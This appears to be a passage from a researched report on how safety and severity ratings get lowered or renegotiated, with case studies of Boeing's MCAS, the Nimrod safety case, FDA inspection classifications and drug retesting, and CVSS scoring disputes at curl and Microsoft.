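Boeing's choice of category also reduced scrutiny of MCAS. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on earlier 737s. One explained by email that emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee with FAA authority approved the plan. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General later concluded that FAA engineers had not examined MCAS more closely because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only under limited conditions.

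Test pilots had found that the MAX handled badly when it came close to stalling at low speed, and on 30 March 2016 Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign of MCAS. It could now activate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, where the original limit was 0.6.

The change made a slow reaction far more dangerous. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second. It would have reached the old limit in little more than two seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond to one activation would have faced no more movement than a pilot who took four. Under the new limit, the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten. MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had corrected the movement.

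Boeing did not reassess the rating. In a presentation to the FAA in December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing acknowledged that it had finished its failure analysis before the redesign and had not repeated the analysis afterward. The description in its hazard table still contained the preliminary limits. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found that Boeing had not consistently updated the hazard assessment, and that some of the certification papers sent to the FAA did not describe the low-speed expansion.

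One engineer asked about raising the MCAS rating in 2012, and in 2016 Boeing changed the design without asking again. The evidence does not show anyone lowering the rating. An auditor who searched Boeing's files for downgraded hazards would have missed the problem, because the rating had become outdated without anyone editing it.

Boeing's engineers came close to finding the problem in June 2016. A test pilot noticed that MCAS was undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft, and logged the fault. One engineer, who had asked the previous December whether a single failed sensor could wrongly trigger MCAS, wanted a closer look. Another asked whether this was a safety or a certification issue. A colleague replied that he did not think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim. Another colleague believed that MCAS would shut down at once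 if its sensor data were faulty, but it did not shut down on either fatal flight.

Participants in a review meeting on 22 June decided on a small adjustment with no additional flight tests. They saw no need for a redesign to address a faulty sensor, because other systems would also be reacting and MCAS was "small in comparison". Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage repeated activations with well-understood techniques. They had recorded this reasoning in an email, not in the formal certification papers, so a reviewer who read only those papers could not question it.

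A few hours after the redesign won approval, the 737's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing delete MCAS from the flight crew's manual. He wrote that it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did. In internal documents, Boeing had justified the hazardous rating partly by "pilot training to recognize the runaway". Boeing held that pilots already knew the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, whatever the cause. That is a reasonable argument about the procedure, but it assumes that pilots would recognise the fault. A failed sensor also set off several other warnings, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to all of them at once.

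Boeing also deferred a related finding. In 2017 it discovered that an alert was inoperative on more than 80 percent of its MAX aircraft. The alert was meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing sent the problem report only to the software supplier, planned to correct the software in 2020, and did not publicly acknowledge the fault until after the first crash.

### Boeing's account and the FAA's

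Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the FAA that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw it operate during test flights. The inspector general's findings partly support this. FAA employees involved in flight tests knew of the change, Courthouse News reported, but certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. The information had therefore reached the agency but not the people who would have judged the rating. The inspector general also faulted Boeing for failing to submit certification documents about the modifications, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

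Even those people would have struggled to challenge it. Boeing gave the FAA a summary of its hazard assessment and kept the detailed assumptions in internal documents. The FAA had at first reserved approval of the main safety analyses for itself, but handed it to Boeing's authorised staff in the last months before certification. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail itself until January 2019. Several of its certification engineers told the inspector general that they had not seen a full picture of how MCAS worked until then.

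Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, had approved the redesign. He told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had been too slow to respond. He said he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. Stephen Dickson, who headed the FAA from 2019, pointed to the well-known procedure when asked about the test pilot's slow response. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, said that what the agency learned after the first crash raised no serious red flags for him, because the design philosophy relied on pilots to act. All three answers rested on the assumption that pilots would act in time, which the 2012 test had put in doubt.

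The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash and issued an order reminding pilots of the runaway-stabiliser procedure. In a December 2018 risk analysis, it estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS was not corrected. Boeing was still working on the correction when the second aircraft crashed in March 2019.

The FAA and the DOT Office of Inspector General both concluded that Boeing had complied with the rules. The FAA's draft review of early 2019 noted gaps in what Boeing had told it, but no "noncompliances". In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Inspector General's office said that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but attributed a significant misunderstanding of MCAS to limitations in FAA guidance. The House committee's report, written by Democratic staff,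 is much harsher about Boeing's conduct. The committee's leading Republicans, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, emphasised in a statement published by AJOT as *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement* that the FAA had followed its process. They also accepted that the FAA and Boeing had to re-examine the assumptions behind the decisions.

If the compliance verdict is right, the rules allowed a hazard rating to stay in place after the design it described had changed. Boeing has since redesigned MCAS so that it compares both sensors and does not activate repeatedly, and Congress tightened certification law in 2020.

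### The DC-10 cargo door

In 1972 the FAA weakened a safety remedy that was about to become compulsory. On 12 June a rear cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure collapsed part of the cabin floor and damaged the control cables beneath it, but the crew landed safely. FAA staff prepared an airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must obey. The agency dropped it after a telephone call between its administrator, John Shaffer, and Jackson McGowen, who ran the manufacturer's Douglas division. The manufacturer instead issued service bulletins, which airlines had no legal duty to follow. On 3 March 1974 the rear cargo door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 shortly after it left Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control, and all 346 people on board died. A compulsory order might not have prevented the crash, because factory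 records wrongly showed that workers had already made an important modification to that aircraft's door. The order would have helped only if it had led someone to inspect the door itself. The FAA made the changes mandatory after the crash.

### Nimrod: a safety case with the ratings missing

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in the air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official inquiry. He recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that the aircraft's safety case had been the best chance to prevent the loss.

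BAE Systems, the defence company responsible for the Nimrod's design, prepared most of that safety case between 2001 and 2005. The work cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. By then the Nimrod had been in service for over 30 years, so the safety case was a retrospective check and could not delay a launch. BAE's milestone was the customer's acceptance of the document.

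Each hazard in the document needed a risk category and a disposition. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open", meaning work on them was unfinished, and 30 percent "unclassified", meaning they had no risk category. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, which covered a fire around the hot ducts. These figures come from Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*.

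A launch gate like the one described earlier would have stopped the sign-off if a possibly fatal hazard was still open. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had properly completed the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it had deliberately withheld how many hazards remained open and unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading any of them.

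The Nimrod project team eventually reviewed the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not, and judged that the team had rated it on an inadequate and unrealistic basis. The team had the reports that listed the open hazards, whereas in the MAX case the FAA lacked the document that would have cast doubt on the rating.

Time pressure explains part of the failure. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had planned the work poorly, rushed it and cut corners, which could explain why it never finished analysing some hazards. But BAE could have delivered the document on time and marked it incomplete, so time pressure does not explain why it failed to disclose the unfinished work at the handover, or why two other organisations approved reports they had not properly read. Haddon-Cave put more weight on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway after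 three decades of flying, which had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. He also criticised pressure within the Ministry of Defence to save money. BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised.

The project team also had time to correct the rating after the handover. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". XV230 flew for almost two more years with the fire hazard still present.

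## How are findings about drugs and drug factories renegotiated?

In American drug regulation, a second review of the evidence is a formal step. FDA inspectors visit a factory and recommend a classification for what they find. If they recommend the most serious one, a different office decides whether it stands, and the company can argue its case before that decision. Findings are also renegotiated inside factories, when tests fail, and at the top of the FDA, where a senior official can overrule the scientists who review a new drug.

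### From the inspector's form to the final class

Inspectors who find significant problems list them as observations on Form 483 and go through it with the company's managers at the end of the visit. The form has no severity rating. That comes in the following weeks, while the company is writing its reply.

The FDA (2017) set out the steps in an agreement between its field inspectors and its Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which approves most medicines. After a routine inspection, the inspectors have two days to tell the centre that a factory may deserve "official action indicated", the worst class. They have until day 45 to finish their report and justify the class they propose. The centre's Office of Manufacturing Quality makes the final decision by day 90. If it chooses a milder class, it must give the inspectors' office its reasons in writing. The centre can also select companies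 that received a milder class for later meetings or requests for information.

The Office of Manufacturing Quality is therefore the severity owner for the worst class. When the inspectors' office sees no need for further action, it picks one of the two milder classes and closes the inspection itself. Only harsh ratings get a second opinion under this procedure, which makes it a one-sided re-review. The FDA has good reason to check them, since it may have to defend an enforcement action in court. But headquarters is more likely to correct an inspector who was too strict than one who was too lenient.

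The worst class holds up drug approvals and may delay government contracts. The FDA aims to inspect an American factory again within six months of finalising the classification. In the 2024 financial year, 93 percent of the sites in the FDA's catalogue, and 87 percent of those in India, had one of the two milder classes from their latest inspection, according to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*. Even the worst class often brings no public rebuke. Farquhar's *FDA Warning Letters Dipped, But Don't Get Cozy* reports that an FDA official counted 163 inspections with that class in the six months to March 2023, and that about 26 percent of them led to a warning letter.

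### Mylan's unsent letter and Biocon's corrections

On 7 November 2016, after a tip, three FDA inspectors arrived at a factory in Morgantown, West Virginia, owned by Mylan, then the second-largest maker of generic drugs. According to a 2019 Bloomberg investigation, reprinted by Financial Advisor, they found thousands of files that seemed to record forbidden exploratory tests, in which a laboratory tests a sample unofficially so that it can keep a failure out of the records. The inspectors suspected that staff had then recorded passing scores for drugs that had originally failed. They also found bins of shredded documents, including quality-control records, in areas where workers were supposed to keep every piece of paper.

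FDA staff drafted a warning letter that would have allowed the agency to refuse any application for a new drug made at the plant until Mylan had corrected the problems. The agency never sent the letter, and in July 2017 it left the company to make the corrections itself.

Mylan said it had shown the FDA that the tests belonged to development work and had nothing to do with products on sale. If that was true, the milder outcome may have been correct. The FDA gave no specific reason, saying only that it weighs inspectors' findings, follow-up with the company and other factors. Scott Gottlieb had become FDA commissioner two months before the decision and had made faster approval of generics a priority. A warning letter to Mylan would have hindered that, which is a possible motive, but the timing alone can't show that it influenced anyone. The agency's rules entitle the inspectors' office, but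 not the public, to a written explanation of a downgrade.

The FDA did send the Morgantown plant a warning letter in November 2018, after a later inspection found poor cleaning of equipment. Those faults were different from the earlier ones, so the letter doesn't show whether the agency should have sent one after the earlier inspection.

The downgrade at Biocon's factory in Bangalore had a clearer basis. In mid-2017 inspectors found visible particles in sterile injectable drugs and poor practices for keeping production sterile. FDA officials proposed "official action indicated", the worst class. This could have delayed two approvals Mylan was waiting for, both for medicines made by Biocon: a copy of the cancer drug Herceptin and a copy of Neulasta, which helps patients fight infection during chemotherapy. According to Pink Sheet's *How Biocon Site Prevented FDA 'OAI' Finding From Derailing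 Biosimilars*, Biocon addressed the key problems, and in November the agency closed the inspection as "voluntary action indicated". It approved the Herceptin copy on 1 December.

Biocon changed its factory as well as its classification, so this was more a repair than a reclassification. It also helped that Biocon acted early. A company that satisfies the FDA while the worst class is still only proposed never receives it, but once that class is final, the agency generally reinspects the site before lifting it. This rewards quick repairs, though it also gives a company with a drug awaiting approval a strong reason to spend the weeks before the decision arguing.

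### Sun Pharma's banned factory and exempted drugs

The FDA did not withdraw its harsh judgement of Sun Pharma's factory in Halol, India, but let some of the factory's drugs through anyway. ProPublica, a news organisation, traced the history through the company's letters to the agency. In 2014 inspectors saw water dripping from the ceiling into buckets in a sterile manufacturing area. In a warning letter the next year, the FDA called the factory's drugs "adulterated", the legal term for drugs made in a way that could compromise their quality. Sun promised to spend $218 million on improvements. Inspectors found more problems in 2016 and 2018. In December 2018 they noted that Sun had corrected earlier faults, but a month later the company recalled 135,000 vials of vecuronium bromide, a muscle relaxant used in surgery, because of glass particles.

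Another inspection in December 2019 alarmed the FDA enough that it held an urgent call with Sun. Yet the agency's drug-shortage staff also contacted the company to make sure it would keep producing the cancer drug doxorubicin. The FDA left the team that oversaw the inspections out of a series of important discussions. One member of that team wrote to colleagues that including the inspection division from the start would have been "very helpful".

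In December 2022 the FDA banned the factory from exporting to the United States but immediately exempted more than a dozen of its drugs. Five were still exempt in mid-2025, including doxorubicin and the muscle relaxant that Sun had recalled. Inspectors returned that June and found dirty equipment and impurities in injectable drugs, much as inspectors had 11 years earlier. Sun announced in September that the FDA had classified the plant as "official action indicated", according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Not a good week for India’s Sun Pharma and API manufacturer Hikal* (2025).

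An exemption of this kind works like a waiver. Officials left the findings, the classification and the ban in place but exempted named products from the ban. Halol was one of many such cases. ProPublica found that since 2013 the FDA had exempted at least 150 drugs or ingredients from more than 20 banned foreign factories, nearly all of them in India. The agency granted more than 50 exemptions for two plants owned by another company, Intas, when it banned them.

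The FDA was trying to prevent shortages. More than 200 critical drugs were scarce around 2010, partly because FDA enforcement had forced some production lines to close. In 2012 a House committee blamed the agency for action that had "essentially shutdown 30%" of manufacturing capacity. By then Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, had moved the shortage staff up to report directly to her deputy. After that, they joined the discussions whenever the compliance team wanted to punish a factory.

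Woodcock defended the exemptions as practical. She said that without them, the FDA might have had to turn to a "totally unknown manufacturer". The agency also required extra testing of exempted drugs, with oversight by outside consultants. A former official involved in the decisions thought this made the chance of a bad drug "tiny". Current and former inspectors objected that the FDA was relying on companies it had banned partly for unreliable test results. The FDA did not routinely test the drugs itself, and Woodcock acknowledged that doing so would have increased confidence in them.

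ProPublica counted more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories. The complaints cited about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. Patients on these drugs may fall ill for unrelated reasons, so the complaints don't show that the drugs caused harm. But the FDA did not look for patterns in the complaints, so it couldn't rule out harm.

A shortage of a cancer drug can also kill patients, so an exemption may well be the safer choice for a particular medicine. The case for an exemption is strongest when someone compares the two dangers for each drug, sets an end date and tells the people who will take it. The FDA withdrew some exemptions once a shortage had passed, but others lasted for years, and the agency told ProPublica that it kept no comprehensive list. Margaret Hamburg, who was FDA commissioner when the exemptions began, said she would have been "disturbed" to learn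 that the policy was open-ended. Congress had required yearly reports on how the agency relaxed its rules to prevent shortages, but the FDA first mentioned these exemptions in 2024, in a footnote.

Stricter classes may not worsen shortages. In *Protecting Seniors' Access to Essential Medications*, staff of the Senate Special Committee on Aging cited a 2025 study in which "official action" outcomes reduced the risk of shortage by 96.4 percent, possibly because companies invest in quality when they expect penalties. The effect is surprisingly large, and the staff called for more research before anyone relies on it.

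### How often does headquarters lower a rating?

Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2025), wrote to the FDA on 18 September 2025. They asked how many classifications the drug centre had downgraded or changed from the inspectors' recommendation in each year from 2020 to 2025. They also asked what measures of shortage the centre used when it reclassified a factory, and set a deadline of 15 October.

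No yearly count appears to have become public since. Marty Makary, the commissioner who received the letter, resigned in May 2026. His acting successor also resigned, and the government named another acting commissioner in December, according to Bascom and Cooper (2026) in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. Congress has also weakened a drug-labeling bill that would have helped patients use such information. Before a Senate vote, lawmakers removed the bill's requirement for a code identifying the factory, as Roy (2026) reported in *A Clear Watering Down*.

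The nearest published rate comes from a different FDA programme, which inspects the doctors, laboratories and companies that test drugs on people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme's records for the financial years 2012 to 2020 in *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). Inspectors recommended the most serious rating, "official action indicated", 381 times, and reviewers at the drug centre lowered 223 of those ratings, or 59 percent. The reviewers raised 55 of about 6,700 milder recommendations to the most serious rating.

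Those two figures exaggerate the imbalance, because a rating that starts at the top of the scale can only go down. Across all three classes, reviewers lowered 327 ratings and raised 170, a ratio of about two to one. FDA officials gave some respectable reasons for changing ratings. Researchers sometimes find a missing document after the inspector has left, and the same conduct can break one study's protocol but not another's.

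Of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed, ten said they gathered extra evidence or held several discussions to support a recommendation of official action. Four pointed out that they had less time to do this, because a report recommending official action, the worst class, was due in five days and other reports in 30. An inspector short of time can avoid the extra work and the shorter deadline by proposing the milder class, and the statistics will then show no downgrade.

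The FDA sometimes acted on a problem despite a lower classification. In a preliminary analysis, the agency found that its reviewers had recommended steps such as excluding data or requesting more information for 21 percent of the brand-name drug applications that involved inspections. Factories may also differ from clinical research, where the work is usually over by the time the inspector arrives and can't be repaired. The 59 percent is therefore a poor estimate for factories, but it shows that the FDA can produce the kind of count the senators wanted.

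### Failed tests inside the factory

Drug companies rate far more findings than the FDA does. When workers depart from an approved procedure, the factory records a deviation, and many companies sort deviations into three levels. A minor deviation should have no effect on the drug, a major one might affect its quality, and a critical one could harm a patient. The level usually determines how deeply staff investigate and who must approve the outcome. American rules give the factory's quality unit the power to accept or reject a batch, which makes that unit the severity owner inside the company.

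Workers can also alter data so that no deviation is recorded. At Intas, employees inspected finished products by eye for particles and other defects, and too many defects would have triggered a deviation and an investigation. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA found employees had altered the counts in at least nine inspections to keep batches within the limits.

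Retesting is a less obvious way to get rid of a finding. When a sample falls outside the limits for a drug's strength or purity, the laboratory has an out-of-specification result. A retest may show that the chemist made a mistake, but it also gives a bad batch another chance to pass. If a bad batch has a one-in-five chance of passing any single test, chemists who test it up to five times and stop at the first pass will clear it about two times in three. They would have no reason to retest a bad batch that passed the first time.

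In a 1993 case between the US government and the generic drug maker Barr Laboratories, federal judge Alfred Wolin ruled that a company could discard a failed test result if it showed that the laboratory had made an error. If the fault lay in production, the failed result was genuine and further testing could not cancel it. Wolin accepted that chemists might need some retests to find the cause, but they could not keep retesting a batch until it passed. He also objected to averaging that hid a failed result among good ones.

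The FDA's current guidance, revised in 2022, follows the same reasoning. Chemists should look for a laboratory error before they throw away the test solutions. The company should set the maximum number of retests in advance, and a second chemist should carry them out. If nobody finds an error, passing retests do not invalidate the original failure, and the quality unit has to consider all the results together.

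The guidance still allows some judgement. In one of its examples, a batch must contain between 90 and 110 percent of the stated dose. The first test gives 89.5 percent, and seven retests all give about 99 percent. If a full investigation finds no fault in the laboratory or the factory, and the batch's other tests agree with the retests, the quality unit may conclude that the first result was misleading and release the batch. This differs from testing until something passes, because the failed result stays in the file and the quality unit has to explain it.

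Some companies kept the older habit long after the Barr ruling. RAPS reported that FDA inspectors found Apotex Research in India had a practice of retesting samples after failed or otherwise undesirable results. In 2019 the agency warned another Indian company, Glenmark, for not adequately investigating such results and customer complaints (Mezher, 2019, *FDA Warns Indian, Bahamian Drugmakers*).

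### When a senior official overrules the reviewers

Before a new drug reaches the market, FDA scientists review the evidence that it works. A finding that the evidence is too weak can block approval, but a more senior official may disagree. In 2016 Woodcock disagreed with such a finding about eteplirsen, Sarepta's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this disease make almost no dystrophin, a muscle protein. They lose the ability to walk and usually die young.

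Sarepta's main study had only 12 boys. It compared their walking over several years with that of untreated boys from other studies. But effort affects a walking test, and everyone knew who was taking the drug. The FDA could still grant accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes a biological measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Here the measure was dystrophin. In a later study, the boys' average level rose from 0.16 percent of normal to 0.44 percent after 48 weeks. The reviewers thought this was far too little to matter. The FDA's outside advisers agreed, voting seven to six against the case for accelerated approval.

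Woodcock decided to approve the drug. She argued that even a small increase in dystrophin might help, and that the law allowed flexibility for a rare and fatal disease with no good treatment. Ellis Unger, who led the office that reviewed the drug, appealed to the commissioner. He called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo" and feared that approval would give thousands of families false hope and lead other companies to expect the same low standard.

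An internal board heard the appeal. Its chair, Luciana Borio, recorded that Woodcock had talked about Sarepta's need for money to continue its research. This was the weakest part of Woodcock's case, because a company's finances do not affect whether dystrophin predicts a benefit, although she did not base her decision on it. Robert Califf, the commissioner, deferred to Woodcock's authority, and the FDA approved eteplirsen that September. The agency required another trial, and the label stated that nobody had yet established a clinical benefit.

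The reviewers may have been right about the science, but Woodcock left their finding on the record. The FDA published Unger's objections, Woodcock's reply and the commissioner's ruling, so doctors could see that the agency's own experts disagreed and why. At Morgantown, by contrast, the public learned about the unsent letter from journalists.

More recent disputes have been about how long reviewers get. In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher for companies whose drugs served national priorities. It promised them a decision within one to two months, instead of the usual ten to twelve. Experts from several disciplines would meet for a single day to discuss the evidence. Richard Pazdur, a veteran regulator of cancer drugs, became head of the drug centre that November and filed for retirement about three weeks later. According to news reports, he had questioned whether the voucher scheme was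 lawful. Earlier research had linked approvals just before ordinary FDA deadlines with more safety problems afterwards, and the voucher's deadline is much tighter. Reviewers with doubts about a drug would have a few weeks to assemble their case under a voucher, whereas Unger's team had more than a year to assemble its case against eteplirsen.

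## How do software teams downgrade security flaws and release blockers?

Many software teams rate the severity of security flaws with a formula called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts the answers to eight questions about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. People choose the answers, and changing one can lower the score below the level that blocks a release. A team can also decide that a report does not describe a security flaw, in which case nobody has to score it.

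### One answer and two ratings

Version 3.1 of CVSS calculates a flaw's base score from eight answers. Four describe the attack: where the attacker must be, whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a user must do something. A fifth covers whether the damage spreads to other components. The last three rate the harm to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of information or services. A score from 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and anything higher is critical.

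Suppose the insulin-pump company discovers that a stranger on the internet can download its users' dosing records. The company's rule is that no version ships with a flaw scored 7.0 or higher. The attacker needs no account and no help from a user, but cannot alter the records or shut anything down. A tester enters these answers and rates the attack's complexity as low. The formula adds a number for harm to a number for ease of attack:

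- Harm: 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60
- Ease: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The total rounds up to 7.5, which is high, so the release stops. A developer then points out that the download works only while a server is restarting, and that the attacker cannot cause a restart. He changes the attack complexity from low to high, which lowers its value from 0.77 to 0.44 and the exploitability score to 2.22. The new total is 5.9, which is medium, so the release can go ahead.

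The developer may be right, since the standard defines complexity by conditions beyond the attacker's control. But if the server restarts every night, an attacker only has to wait for the restart.

The company's 7.0 limit is a simple bug bar, a rule set in advance about which flaws a team must fix before release. If the team can't meet the rule, it can defer the fix to a later version, or a manager can sign a risk acceptance. Both options can leave the flaw's 7.5 score on record, and a signed acceptance also identifies who decided to ship. A deferral without a date may last indefinitely.

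### How far raters disagree

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of six and a half years. Each rated four real flaws from a set of eight. One participant compared asking ten people for their opinion to tossing ten coins. For one flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70 percent said the attack came over the network and 30 percent said it was local. Participants also split roughly 60 to 40 on whether damage spread to other components, for all five flaws checked.

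The researchers deliberately chose questions that experts found troublesome, so raters may agree more on other questions. Experience made no measurable difference to accuracy. Raters who consulted the official documentation while scoring were more accurate, but about 30 percent of all raters had never read it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their flaws again, and 68 percent of them changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 67 stayed the same, 27 went up and 24 went down, though no release depended on them. If ratings of blocking flaws change at the same rate, a team that rescored only those flaws would lower the severity of about one in five, even if everyone scored honestly.

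Raters can also choose their answers to get the score they want. One participant thought a missing security setting deserved a low rating, and got it by "arbitrarily selecting Physical attack vector", which means the attacker has to touch the device. The participant had nothing to gain and openly admitted doing this. Without that comment, the eight answers would have looked like any others.

### Vendors' scores and the national database

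The US National Vulnerability Database used to provide a second opinion by having its analysts score published flaws, even when the organisation that submitted a flaw, often the product's vendor, had already scored it. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared the two sets of scores up to January 2025 and found that they differed for 26,931 of about 44,000 flaws, or 61 percent.

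The study gives little sign that vendors generally score their own products leniently, though they have an obvious motive to. Zhang and colleagues report that vendors who disagree with the database tend to score flaws 1.2 points higher than it does. That overstates the result, because the 1.2 is a statistical model's estimate of the difference between vendors and other kinds of submitter. The model's starting point is about 1.5 points below the database, so vendors end up about 0.3 points below it, before small adjustments for factors such as description length.

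Some of the disagreement is legitimate. A company that ships software with an extra protection switched on can reasonably score a flaw lower than the software's original developers would. The database's analysts said they might have to assume the worst when a description left out key facts, which raises their scores.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, announced that from 15 April 2026 it would usually not add its own score if the submitter had supplied one. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had risen by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff could not keep up. Under the old policy, analysts checked low and high scores alike. Now a vendor's low score may go unchecked unless a user requests a separate score for that flaw.

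### Inflated scores at curl

Outside scorers can also badly overrate a flaw. In December 2024, several websites reported a "critical" security flaw in curl, a free data-transfer tool with more than 20 billion installations. Curl's founder wrote to the project's mailing list that its own team had rated the flaw low when announcing it that week (Stenberg, 2024, *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans*). The team does not use CVSS because it thinks one number cannot suit every use of the tool. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which fills in missing scores, had given the flaw a CVSS score of 9.1.

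In *CVSS is dead to us*, Stenberg (2025) recounts asking CISA to lower a CVSS score to at least 5.3, a figure he could get the calculator to produce. Within ninety minutes, CISA changed it to 3.4 without explanation.

The curl team asked for a lower rating on a flaw in its own product, and an official body immediately lowered it further than the team had asked. This looks suspicious from the outside, but the code, the flaw and the repair were all public, so anyone could check the team's reasoning. The team had already published the repair, so the lower score did not excuse anyone from making one.

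An earlier dispute was closer to the pump example. Curl's team rated a 2022 flaw as medium, partly because an attacker would have only a very short time to use it. The national database scored it 9.8, as Stenberg complained in *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels* (2023). His team knows the code far better than a government analyst with thousands of other flaws to score, but it wasn't entirely disinterested, because the rewards it paid for reported flaws at the time depended on their severity.

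Inflated severity scores also cause harm. Stenberg has heard of users whose contracts require them to address every alert within a set number of days, and of others who deleted parts of their operating system to silence a warning. A rule against ever lowering a score would prevent anyone from correcting inflated ones.

### Microsoft's "security boundary"

Andrew Harris worked on a Microsoft team that responded to break-ins at the company's most sensitive customers. While investigating one in 2016, he began examining a program that let employees sign in once and then use nearly all their work software, including cloud services. He concluded that intruders who had broken into a customer's own server could pose as employees in the cloud and leave almost no trace. ProPublica published his account in June 2024.

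Harris reported the weakness to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the group that decides which reported flaws the company needs to fix. Its staff declined to act, arguing that an intruder would first have to break into the customer's server, and that this server, not the later step into the cloud, was the "security boundary". Security researchers who dealt with the centre had T-shirts made with a blank space followed by "is not a security boundary". Former employees said "security boundary" had no formal definition at the time.

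The centre was short of staff and received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month. Dustin Childs, who had worked there, said that the shortage trained people to look for a way to "won't fix". They also often told researchers that a repair would come in "v-next", the product's next version, which could be years away. (Some outside researchers limit such delays by setting a fixed date for publishing a flaw.)

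Harris next approached the managers of the login product. He accepted that a full fix would take time and suggested that Microsoft tell customers to turn off single sign-on in the meantime. By Harris's account, product manager Mark Morowczynski objected that a public warning would alert attackers and that federal employees could no longer use their required smart cards to access the cloud. Morowczynski also said that the proposal could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars, and would give up an advantage over Okta, a rival whose users had to sign in twice. Harris recalled that he called the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one".

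The first two objections were about real drawbacks for customers, but the contract and the competition with Okta did not affect how dangerous the weakness was. Former employees also said that product managers' pay was tied to releasing new features, so they had little reason to hurry a repair. But the response centre had already ruled on technical grounds before Harris went to the product team. Commercial pressure therefore explains the refusal to warn customers better than it explains the original ruling.

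The security company CyberArk published the same weakness in 2017, but the centre did not change its position. Many outside experts were also unworried. When CyberArk had raised the matter in a private chat group of researchers, the others asked what the big deal was. This supports Microsoft's later statement to ProPublica that its assessment had received multiple reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus". In 2018 Harris learned that intruders could also get past extra login checks, such as codes sent by text message. By then the centre had published a definition of "security boundary", but the problem still did not meet it.

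Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, news broke of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian state hackers used the weakness to steal data from several federal agencies, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to switch off the single sign-on, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. The company won a share of the Pentagon contract, and in 2022 it began to offer the long-term alternative that the product team had promised Harris.

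In 2021 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the attackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any of the company's products or services. His statement was consistent with the centre's ruling, since its staff had seen no boundary crossed and so had recorded no vulnerability. Smith also said that the hackers had used the technique in only 15 percent of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then.

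Harris now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor, but his account has other support. Three former colleagues remembered him complaining at the time, a New York police official confirmed that Harris had warned him, and Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. On the day the investigation appeared, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that Smith's prepared testimony accepted responsibility for every issue in a government report criticizing Microsoft. But that report was about a different attack, by hackers linked to China, so Smith was not conceding that Harris had been right.

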